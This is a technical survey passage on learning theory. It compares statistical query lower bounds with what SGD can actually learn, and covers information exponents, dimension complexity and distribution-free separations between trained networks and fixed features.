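A statistical query (SQ) oracle may return any answer within the tolerance, so a lower-bound proof can use answers that hide the information the learner needs. In SGD, the error is the difference between the gradient on one example and the population gradient. This error averages to zero, depends on the data, changes as the weights move, and is not chosen to hide the target. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that SQ-type bounds apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the population loss.

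Worst-case errors can make a problem look much harder than it is. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2020) studies a family of problems that includes finding a hidden unit vector v from n × n matrices, each equal to vvᵀ plus independent standard Gaussian noise in every entry. The SQ bound predicts that a learner needs about n² samples, but gradient methods need only about n.

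To see why, average N samples into a matrix M and maximise wᵀMw by gradient steps from a random unit vector w. Apart from a factor of 2, the first gradient is (w·v)v plus noise. With n = 1,000 and N = 100,000:

- The signal has length about 1/√n, or 0.03.
- The noise has length about √(n/N), or 0.1, but it points in a random direction, so its component along v is only about 1/√N, or 0.003.

The signal is therefore ten times as large as the noise in the signal's direction, and later steps amplify the signal. An adversary allowed the same total error of 0.1 could use 0.03 of it to cancel the signal. To prevent this, √(n/N) must be below 1/√n, which requires more than n² samples, which is a million here.

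*On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries* (Li, Nikolov and colleagues, 2019) provides a more extreme case. The task is to estimate the mean of random n × n matrices, each with operator norm at most 1, to a fixed accuracy in that norm. The operator norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. An SQ learner needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks polynomially in n, so the predicted number of samples is polynomial in n. The true number is of order log n, which SGD on a suitable linear loss achieves because its updates add up the sampled matrices.

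Small errors in the entries of a matrix can add up to a large error in operator norm. If every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix is too high by 0.01, the error matrix has operator norm 1. If the errors are ±0.01 with random signs, the norm is only about 0.2.

Barzilai and Shamir add an example with labelled data, in which the label equals one unknown bit out of n. About log n examples are enough to identify the bit, and SGD on a certain sparsely connected network needs no more than that. If the oracle answers with whole vectors and may shift each one by a distance τ, the learner needs at least τ²n/2 queries, or n/2 examples if each query uses 1/τ² fresh examples. This is weaker evidence against the SQ model than the other two examples, because it depends on measuring the error of a whole vector. With a separate tolerance for each entry, the learner can identify the right bit with n queries, one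 about each bit, and can answer them all from a single sample of order log n examples.

Dudeja and Hsu still consider SQ bounds useful. A method that works in the SQ model does not exploit special properties of the sampling noise, so it should also tolerate data that deviate from the assumed model. But this argument concerns robustness and does not establish what SGD can do when the data follow the assumed model.

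### A random walk in many dimensions

SGD can fail because it gets stuck in a poor local minimum, or because the loss is so flat that the gradient is much smaller than the sampling noise. The second problem can occur without the first. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that a model built from small arrays of numbers arranged in a tree can represent the full parity without bad local minima of a certain kind, although gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps.

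Barzilai and Shamir's argument concerns flatness and is easiest to follow for a single unit with output σ(w·x). Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, and let the target depend on x only through v·x, for a hidden unit vector v. By the chain rule, the gradient on example x_t is a_t·x_t, where a_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to w·x_t. After T steps of size γ, the weights are

w_T = w_0 − γ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T).

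Suppose first that every a_t is a fixed number, +1 or −1. The sum in brackets is then a Gaussian random walk that spreads equally in all n directions. Its component along v is about √T, and its total length is about √(nT). The alignment of w with v, meaning |w·v| divided by the length of w, therefore stays near 1/√n however long training lasts. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.001 and a million steps, the weights reach a length of about 100 and a component along v of about 1, so the alignment is still about 0.01.

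In real training, a_t depends on the label, which is what makes learning possible. Each update then has an average part, which is the population gradient, and a remainder with mean zero. The remainders still behave much like a random walk of length γ√(nT). If the population gradient never exceeds length μ, the average parts add up to at most γTμ. Their contribution to the alignment is at most

γTμ / (γ√(nT)) = μ√(T/n).

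This stays below 1/√n until T reaches about 1/μ². The step size cancels, because larger steps amplify the signal and the noise equally.

The size of μ depends in turn on the alignment. For a target with information exponent k, the population gradient at alignment r is at most of order r^(k−1). At r = 1/√n, μ² is about n^(−(k−1)), so the alignment stays small for about n^(k−1) steps. The argument is by induction over steps. While the alignment is small, the population gradient is small, which keeps the alignment small at the next step.

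For k = 1, the population gradient can have constant size from the start, so the estimate 1/μ² is uninformative. But μ√(T/n) cannot reach a constant until T is of order n, so SGD needs at least about n examples for any information exponent.

### The gradient condition number

The random-walk picture can break down if a few rare examples produce most of the movement. The length of the weights grows with the typical size of a_t, while their component along v can grow with its largest possible size. The bound on the alignment therefore contains the square root of

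κ = (largest possible a²) / (average of a²).

When a ReLU unit is trained on the target sin(√n·v·x) with the correlation loss −y·f(x), a_t equals −y on half of the inputs and 0 on the others. The largest value of a² is 1 and the average is about ¼, so κ is about 4 and the bound on the alignment only doubles. If a unit has zero gradient on all but one example in a million, κ is at least a million, and a single example can determine the unit's weights.

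For larger networks, Barzilai and Shamir write the predictor as h(Wx), where W is the matrix of first-layer weights for m units and h stands for all the later layers. The target depends on p hidden directions. The alignment is now the cosine of the smallest angle between the space spanned by the rows of W and the space spanned by the hidden directions. The single number a_t becomes a vector of m derivatives, one for each first-layer sum, and the gradient condition number is

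κ_T = G² / min E[(e·a_t)²].

Here G is the largest possible length of a_t, and the minimum covers all steps up to T and all unit vectors e. The general theorem needs these assumptions:

- Each step uses one fresh example. The inputs have mean zero and nearly constant length, and no direction has heavy tails. Gaussian vectors and uniform ±1 bits both qualify.
- The first-layer weights start out independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n.
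- The length of a_t never exceeds G.
- Some increasing function ψ of the alignment bounds the population gradient of the first layer.
- κ_T stays below a number κ. Up to logarithmic factors, n is at least of order κ²m², and the step size is at most of order 1/(κ²√(mn)).

With probability 1 − δ, the alignment then stays below r = C·√(κmp·log(Tnp/δ)/n), where C is a constant, provided that T ≤ 1/ψ(r)². The later layers may have any structure and may be trained by another method, as long as the assumptions still hold.

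### What plain SGD cannot learn

The applications all use Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss. For networks with one hidden layer, Barzilai and Shamir let the output be the plain sum of the hidden units. Under the correlation loss, each unit then trains as if it were alone, which allows the width to be any polynomial in n. They also prove that κ_T stays bounded for ReLU, GELU, softplus and sine units. (They list the logistic sigmoid too, but its slope vanishes for large inputs, so it does not meet their condition as stated.)

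Their strongest result concerns the periodic target sin(√n·v·x). At n = 10,000, this function completes about 16 cycles whenever v·x changes by 1. When a unit's weights are nearly perpendicular to v, the positive and negative parts of these cycles almost cancel in its population gradient. For a ReLU unit with n = 100 and an alignment of 0.1, this gradient is at most about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

Barzilai and Shamir prove that with step sizes up to 1/n, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value, relative to the size of the network's outputs, for exp(n^(1/3)) steps, so polynomially many examples are not enough. This holds even if the hidden units are sines and a single unit could match the target exactly. Other methods learn these targets efficiently. Earlier proofs that gradient methods fail on these targets needed added or adversarial noise.

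The bound is far from tight for inputs of moderate length. At n = 1,000, exp(n^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 steps, but at n = 1,000,000 it is about 10⁴³. The proof would also work with any exponent below ½ in place of ⅓. By the rough estimate 1/μ², the number of steps would be exponential in n itself.

The other results concern targets with a fixed scale and information exponent k:

| Target | Network | Steps during which SGD learns almost nothing |
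|---|---|---|
| Bounded single-index model | One hidden layer, any polynomial width | About n^(k−1), and at least order n |
| Bounded function of p directions | Any later layers, bounded κ_T, first layer narrower than about √n | About (n/(κmpk))^(k−1), and at least order n/p |

For example, the function z²·exp(−z²) of one hidden direction has information exponent 4. At n = 1,000, plain SGD needs about a billion examples to learn it, ignoring constants and logarithms. A product of p functions such as tanh, each applied to a different hidden direction, has information exponent p, so with five directions SGD needs about n⁴ examples. But many common functions have small exponents. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists ReLU with exponent 1 and |z| with exponent 2, for which the theorem can give only a bound of order n. The theorem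 also excludes polynomials such as z³ − 3z, because it requires the target to be bounded.

Ben Arous and colleagues earlier found the same power n^(k−1) for SGD that rescales the weights after each step. Their analysis also requires step sizes of at most about n^(−k/2) for k ≥ 2, which is 10⁻⁸ for k = 4 and n = 10,000. Barzilai and Shamir's analysis needs no rescaling and allows step sizes up to about 1/√(kn), or 0.005 in the same case.

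The new bound is also higher than the one from correlational queries. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* gives the correlational bound as n^(k/2) examples for k ≥ 2, which is a million in the example with z²·exp(−z²), compared with a billion for plain SGD. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff* (2026), SGD can reach the lower figure if it first smooths the loss. SQ arguments can therefore overestimate how hard a problem is for SGD, as with the noisy matrices, or underestimate it, as here.

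The result for deep networks is harder to apply because it requires very long inputs. With 100 first-layer units, κ = 10, k = 4 and one hidden direction, the input length must be at least 16 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. This measure of alignment makes a limit on width unavoidable, because once the first layer has n independent weight vectors, they span the whole input space and the alignment equals 1 before training begins.

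### Networks and data that escape the bound

The emulation networks of Abbe, Sandon and colleagues learn parities with single-example SGD, so they must violate one of the theorem's assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir point to the gradient condition number κ_T, which is infinite because these networks store data by giving some units a gradient of exactly zero at chosen moments. The networks' initial weights also contain a program, whereas the theorem assumes independent random weights.

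It is not known whether κ_T becomes large only in such artificial networks. Barzilai and Shamir expect it to stay moderate in practice, since engineers use techniques such as batch normalisation and skip connections to keep gradients well behaved. They prove this only for networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU unit with a large negative constant term can be inactive on almost every input, which makes κ_T very large without helping the network to learn. So when κ_T is large, the theorem does not apply, but SGD may still fail.

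The periodic result also does not extend to parities of bits, even though a parity is a sine of the sum of its inputs, up to a shift. For the full parity, the hidden direction is (1, 1, …, 1). A hidden unit with random ±1 weights aligns with this direction only to about 1/√n, but its population gradient shrinks only polynomially in n, which makes the full parity learnable from such weights. No function ψ that covers these weights can be exponentially small at that alignment, so the general theorem gives at most a polynomial bound. No one has proved whether plain SGD fails on the full parity from Gaussian weights.

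Reusing examples avoids the bound for a different reason. The proof requires each example to be independent of the current weights, so that the average update equals the population gradient. When SGD uses an example again, the weights already depend on it, and this dependence brings powers of its label into the gradient. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) shows that using data twice can overcome the limits that the information exponent sets for a single pass.

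Reusing examples does not always reduce the number needed. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) includes a case with the activation z², the correlation loss and weights of fixed length, where training on the full sample amounts to repeatedly multiplying the weights by one fixed matrix. This still needs on the order of n log n examples, no fewer than a single pass. Reuse also cannot lower the exponent for z²·exp(−z²), because no transformation of the labels lowers it.

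Whether successive examples are independent also matters. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), the inputs form a random walk on bit strings, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns any parity of fixed size in about n steps, using batches of about n examples and a loss that depends on more than one example at a time. For comparison, the paper proves a lower bound for SGD with a standard loss, but that bound again assumes limited gradient precision.

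### Larger batches, Adam and the square loss

Barzilai and Shamir prove their theorems only for a batch size of one. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples. The random-walk estimate supports this. Averaging b examples divides the noise by √b, so the signal's contribution to the alignment becomes μ√(Tb/n), which depends on T and b only through Tb, the total number of examples.

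The proof does not cover training the first layer with Adam, because Adam rescales each gradient entry separately. An update is then no longer a multiple of the current input, and the noise no longer spreads equally in all directions.

The choice of loss is a further restriction. The general theorem allows other losses, but only if the population gradient is tiny whenever the alignment is small. Under the square loss, the network's own output can contribute a large gradient even when the weights have no alignment with the target. This difference can affect the number of examples needed. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes a method that uses the square loss, fresh examples and a different learning rate for each layer, and goes beyond what correlational queries can do.

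Barzilai and Shamir published their paper in mid-2026, and no direct reply or extension seems to have appeared since. They leave open whether similar arguments could prove limits on all gradient-based methods, and whether the approach works for targets that depend on many directions.

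## Guarantees that hold for every input distribution

The theorems on sparse parities, staircases and hidden directions assume that the inputs are uniform bits or Gaussian vectors. PAC learning is much more demanding because its guarantee must hold for every input distribution.

The AND of 20 bits is true on about one in a million uniform inputs, so a predictor that always answers "false" is almost never wrong. Under another distribution, the AND could be true half the time, with exactly one of the 20 bits false the rest of the time. The learner would then have to identify all 20 bits.

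Some distributions make learning easier. If each input is +1 with probability ¾, a parity on five positions has a covariance of about 0.047 with each relevant input and zero with every other input, and about ten thousand examples are enough to detect the difference. On uniform inputs, all these covariances are zero. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026) proposes to use such effects by choosing a training distribution that makes learning tractable, even with SGD. A guarantee for every distribution cannot depend on such a choice.

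### Fixed features and dimension complexity

A feature map φ turns each input x into a list of p numbers, and a linear predictor outputs the sign of w·φ(x). The features are fixed if the designer chooses φ before seeing any data. Training then sets only the p weights in w, which is a convex problem. A kernel computes φ(x)·φ(x′) directly from the two inputs. For example, (1 + x·x′)² computes it for the feature map made up of all suitably scaled products of up to two coordinates, without listing them.

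The dimension complexity of a class, written dc, is the smallest p for which a single feature map represents every target in the class exactly. For the four parities on two bits, the obvious map has one feature per parity, but three features are enough:

| Input | φ(x) | Constant 1: w = (1, 1, 1) | x₁: w = (1, 1, −3) | x₂: w = (1, −3, 1) | x₁x₂: w = (3, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
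| (+1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every entry has the sign of the parity in its column. Two features would not be enough. As w turns through a full circle in the plane, the sign of the output on each of the four inputs changes twice, so there are at most eight sign patterns. The four parities and their negatives would need all eight. Neighbouring patterns would then differ on only one input, but any two of these eight functions differ on at least two.

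For parities on n bits, the dimension complexity grows exponentially in n, so no fixed feature map of polynomial size can represent them all.

### What very wide networks learn

The best-known guarantees for arbitrary input distributions came from the study of very wide networks. In 2017 Amit Daniely proved that SGD on a wide enough network performs about as well as the best predictor from a certain kernel. SGD therefore learns constant-degree polynomials with moderate coefficients in polynomial time. In 2018 Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved that wide networks can learn the functions computed by much smaller networks with smooth activations.

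Karchmer and Malach summarise the idea behind much of this work: in a very wide network, training hardly changes the hidden weights. Suppose that a hidden layer has d units with output weights of ±1/√d, and that training shifts each unit's value by 1/√d in the helpful direction. The output then changes by d · (1/√d) · (1/√d) = 1. With a million units, each has to move by only 0.001. For such small movements, the network is almost linear in the change to its weights:

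f_w(x) ≈ f_{w₀}(x) + (w − w₀) · ∇f_{w₀}(x),

where w₀ is the list of initial weights. The gradient ∇f_{w₀}(x) is a feature map fixed before training, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Daniely's kernel uses the values of the last hidden layer at initialisation instead.

A network in this regime has no advantage over fixed features, because anyone could draw the same initial weights, freeze them and fit the linear predictor directly. For polynomials of degree at most 3 on 100 bits, a list of all 166,751 products of up to three inputs would also do. (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang's result for networks with two hidden layers goes somewhat further, since it uses a second-order approximation.)

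Networks do have a provable advantage over fixed features on staircases, but that result assumes uniform bits.

### A limit for coarse gradients

Karchmer and Malach asked whether SGD can go beyond fixed features when it has to work under every distribution. Their theorem concerns SGD with T steps, p weights, batch size b and gradient precision ρ. It assumes that

- bρ² is at least a constant times log(Tp/δ), the condition under which SGD is no stronger than SQ learning, and
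- SGD reaches a square loss of at most 1/10 on every target in the class under every input distribution.

For any probability distribution over the class of targets, the theorem gives a way to draw random features whose number is polynomial in Tp/ρ². For all but a fraction δ of targets drawn from that distribution, some linear combination of these features has a small average error under every input distribution.

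The proof has three steps:

1. Since an SQ learner can imitate the training, the SQ dimension d of the class is at most of order Tp/ρ².
2. Draw another random member g of the class and check it against the target f on one example x. To predict the label of a new input z, use g(z) if g was right on x and −g(z) if it was wrong. If f and g have correlation c, this prediction is right with probability ½ + c²/2. The average of c² is the cross-predictability, which Karchmer and Malach show to be at least of order 1/d⁸.
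3. Boosting, a standard method of combining many slightly useful predictors into an accurate weighted vote, turns about d^24 such features into a good predictor.

The exponent makes the bound very loose. With a million weights, 100,000 steps and ρ = 1/4096, the bound allows about 10⁴³⁸ features. About 10³⁰¹ features are enough to represent any function on 1,000 bits, using one feature for each possible input.

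The published proof also does not fully establish the theorem. Its second step considers one input distribution at a time, so the exceptional targets may differ between distributions, whereas the theorem requires the same exceptions for all of them. A weaker version, which fixes the input distribution before drawing the target, does hold and has a simpler proof. A class of SQ dimension d has VC dimension at most log₂ d, because if the class could label a larger set of inputs in every possible way, it would contain more than d uncorrelated parities. So for any one distribution, there is a list of functions, of size polynomial in d, that contains a close approximation to every target. Polynomially many random members of the class will therefore almost always include one close to the target.

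Karchmer and Malach point out that no such theorem can hold for ρ below 1/(8b), because in that range an emulation network can learn parities under every distribution and random features cannot.

### The question and its SQ version

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether networks lose their advantage over linear models when they must learn under every input distribution. Specifically, they asked whether a natural network that gradient descent trains successfully under every input distribution must take time at least proportional to the dimension complexity of the class. "Natural" excludes networks that emulate Gaussian elimination.

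Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, formalise two questions. If SGD trains a fully connected ReLU network with S weights to error below ¼ in T steps, is dc at most a constant times TS? If an SQ learner makes k queries of tolerance τ, is dc at most a constant times k/τ²?

VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved that dc is small in some special cases. In one, a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms learns targets whose label flips when every input changes sign. Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for any such network f. If SGD reaches an error below 1/(2(n + 1)) under every distribution, the n original inputs are enough as features.

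However, Patel (2026) proved in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* that the answer to the SQ question is, in general, no. The functions in Patel's class take m³ input bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each function is an OR of m ANDs, one for each block, and each AND may use any bits in its block or their negations.

The dimension complexity of this class is 2^Ω(m). The labels form a table with one row per target and one column per input. If p features represent the class, the numbers w·φ(x) form a matrix of rank at most p with the same signs as the table. Razborov and Sherstov had already proved that any matrix with these signs has rank at least 2^Ω(m), so p must be too.

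An SQ learner needs far fewer queries. Suppose m = 10 and the target is true on half of the inputs. At least one of the ten ANDs is then true on at least 5% of the inputs. That AND is never true when the target is false, so it alone predicts the label with accuracy at least 55%. A recent algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren can find a predictor almost as good as the best AND in a block, using exp(Õ(m^(2/3))) queries, where Õ hides powers of log m. Patel's learner runs this algorithm on every block, keeps the best result, and uses boosting to reduce the error to 1%.

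### How a ReLU network learns the same class

Patel's learner is not a neural network, but a month later Barzilai (2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that gradient training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the same class in time exp(Õ(m^(2/3))), again under every input distribution.

The hidden units form m groups, and each group receives only the bits of one block (as 0s and 1s) together with their negations. Barzilai calls these inputs literals. In a block of m² bits, exactly m² of the 2m² literals equal 1, and these are the active ones. The initial weights are small and Gaussian, and training has two stages:

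1. Take one step of sign SGD on the hidden layer, using a batch of labelled examples. Every weight and constant term moves by 1, or stays put if its gradient is zero. While computing the gradient, add independent Gaussian noise to each unit's constant term for each example.
2. Freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights by SGD on fresh examples, using the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. Keep the output weights within a fixed distance of zero, and use their average over the steps.

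In the first stage, some units turn into counters. Many units start with a constant term so negative that they are inactive on every example unless the noise is unusually large. When the noise activates such a unit on a few positive examples, only those examples contribute to its gradient. If the unit's output weight is positive, the step adds 1 to the weight of every literal that is active in at least one of those examples.

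Suppose that a block has four bits and its AND is "x₁ and not x₃", and that the noise activates a unit on the inputs 1001 and 1100. Six of the eight literals are active in at least one of these inputs. The other two are "x₃" and "not x₁", which are exactly the literals that violate the AND. The step raises the weights of the six and leaves these two near zero. On a new input, the weighted sum is therefore 4 minus the number of violations. If the constant term is −3 after the step, the unit computes the AND:

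| Input | Violations | Weighted sum | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0111 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A unit trained only on 1001 would also count "x₂" and "not x₄" as violations, so it would count two violations in the input 1100, even though the AND is true there. More examples make the counter more accurate, but the noise rarely activates a unit on exactly the right set of examples.

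Barzilai therefore accepts counters that are slightly wrong. Under any input distribution, a batch almost certainly contains a set of at most about 2m²/r positive examples whose counter finds no more than r violations on nearly all inputs that satisfy the AND. A greedy procedure builds this set by repeatedly adding a satisfying example from the batch that still has more than r apparent violations. Each addition removes more than r literals from the count, and there are only 2m² literals, so the procedure stops after at most 2m²/r additions.

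The proof uses a polynomial in the number of real violations to separate true ANDs from false ones among the inputs with a count of at most r. The polynomial equals 1 at zero and is close to 0 from 1 to r. Its degree is √r up to a logarithmic factor. A combination of many units can represent the polynomial because each unit keeps its small random initial weights after the step. This part works like the random features of very wide networks, so the first stage learns from the data only which literals to count.

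Both parts require a wide network. For enough units to receive the right set of examples by chance, the network needs exp(Õ(m²/r)) units, and the polynomial needs exp(Õ(√r)) units. The two requirements balance at r = m^(4/3), where both are exp(Õ(m^(2/3))). For m = 1,000, ignoring logarithms, this means r = 10,000, about 200 examples and a polynomial degree of around 100.

The second stage then only has to find good output weights, a convex problem that SGD provably solves. If f_i is close to 1 when the AND in block i is true and close to 0 otherwise, then −1 + 2(f₁ + … + f_m) has the sign of the correct label.

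For any fixed target error below ¼, the training time exp(Õ(m^(2/3))) eventually falls below every fixed power of the dimension complexity as m grows, because the dimension complexity is at least 2^Ω(m). This rules out the proposed lower bound on training time and any polynomial version of it. But the difference appears only for enormous m. Each block has exp(C³·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)) units, and the proof requires C to be at least 960, so even for m = 2 a block needs more than e^(10⁹) units.

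### Exact and approximate features

Barzilai's theorem is compatible with that of Karchmer and Malach because the two use different standards for fixed features. Dimension complexity requires one feature map to represent every target exactly, whereas Karchmer and Malach allow random features, small errors and a few exceptional targets.

Their conditions also exclude Barzilai's algorithm. In the units that become counters, the gradient entries shrink as 1/√J, where J is the number of units per block. Any grid coarse enough for their theorem would round these entries to zero, so the step would leave the weights unchanged. But Patel's learner implies that the class has SQ dimension at most exp(Õ(m^(2/3))), so the argument from random members of the class still applies. For any one input distribution, about that many random features suffice for most targets, although representing all the targets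 exactly takes 2^Ω(m).

The network needs only a small error, so exact representation is a demanding standard for its competitor. Karchmer and Malach cite a 2020 result of Kamath, Montasser and Srebro showing that one class has dimension complexity 2^Ω(n^(1/4)), yet order n⁴/ε random features achieve average error ε for every target in the class and every distribution. Patel and Barzilai answer the question about dimension complexity, but neither rules out a similar reduction in features for the block class, so it remains open whether networks can outperform approximate random features under every distribution.

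### How natural the training is

Barzilai's network is much closer to practice than the emulation networks. It has ReLU units, random initial weights and a standard loss, and its settings depend only on m and the target error. Theorists often train one layer at a time and add noise.

The design uses some knowledge of the class, because the groups of hidden units match the blocks of the targets. A fully connected network would have to learn which bits belong together. The noise is also essential to the proof, because it makes different units respond to different small sets of examples. The procedure is quite different from plain SGD on all the weights, since it uses a single large sign step and a separate second stage.

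Barzilai considers Feldman and colleagues' question settled, which is reasonable if "natural" covers this procedure. The theorem does not directly answer the formal version in VALG, which is narrower because it specifies a fully connected network and SGD. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.
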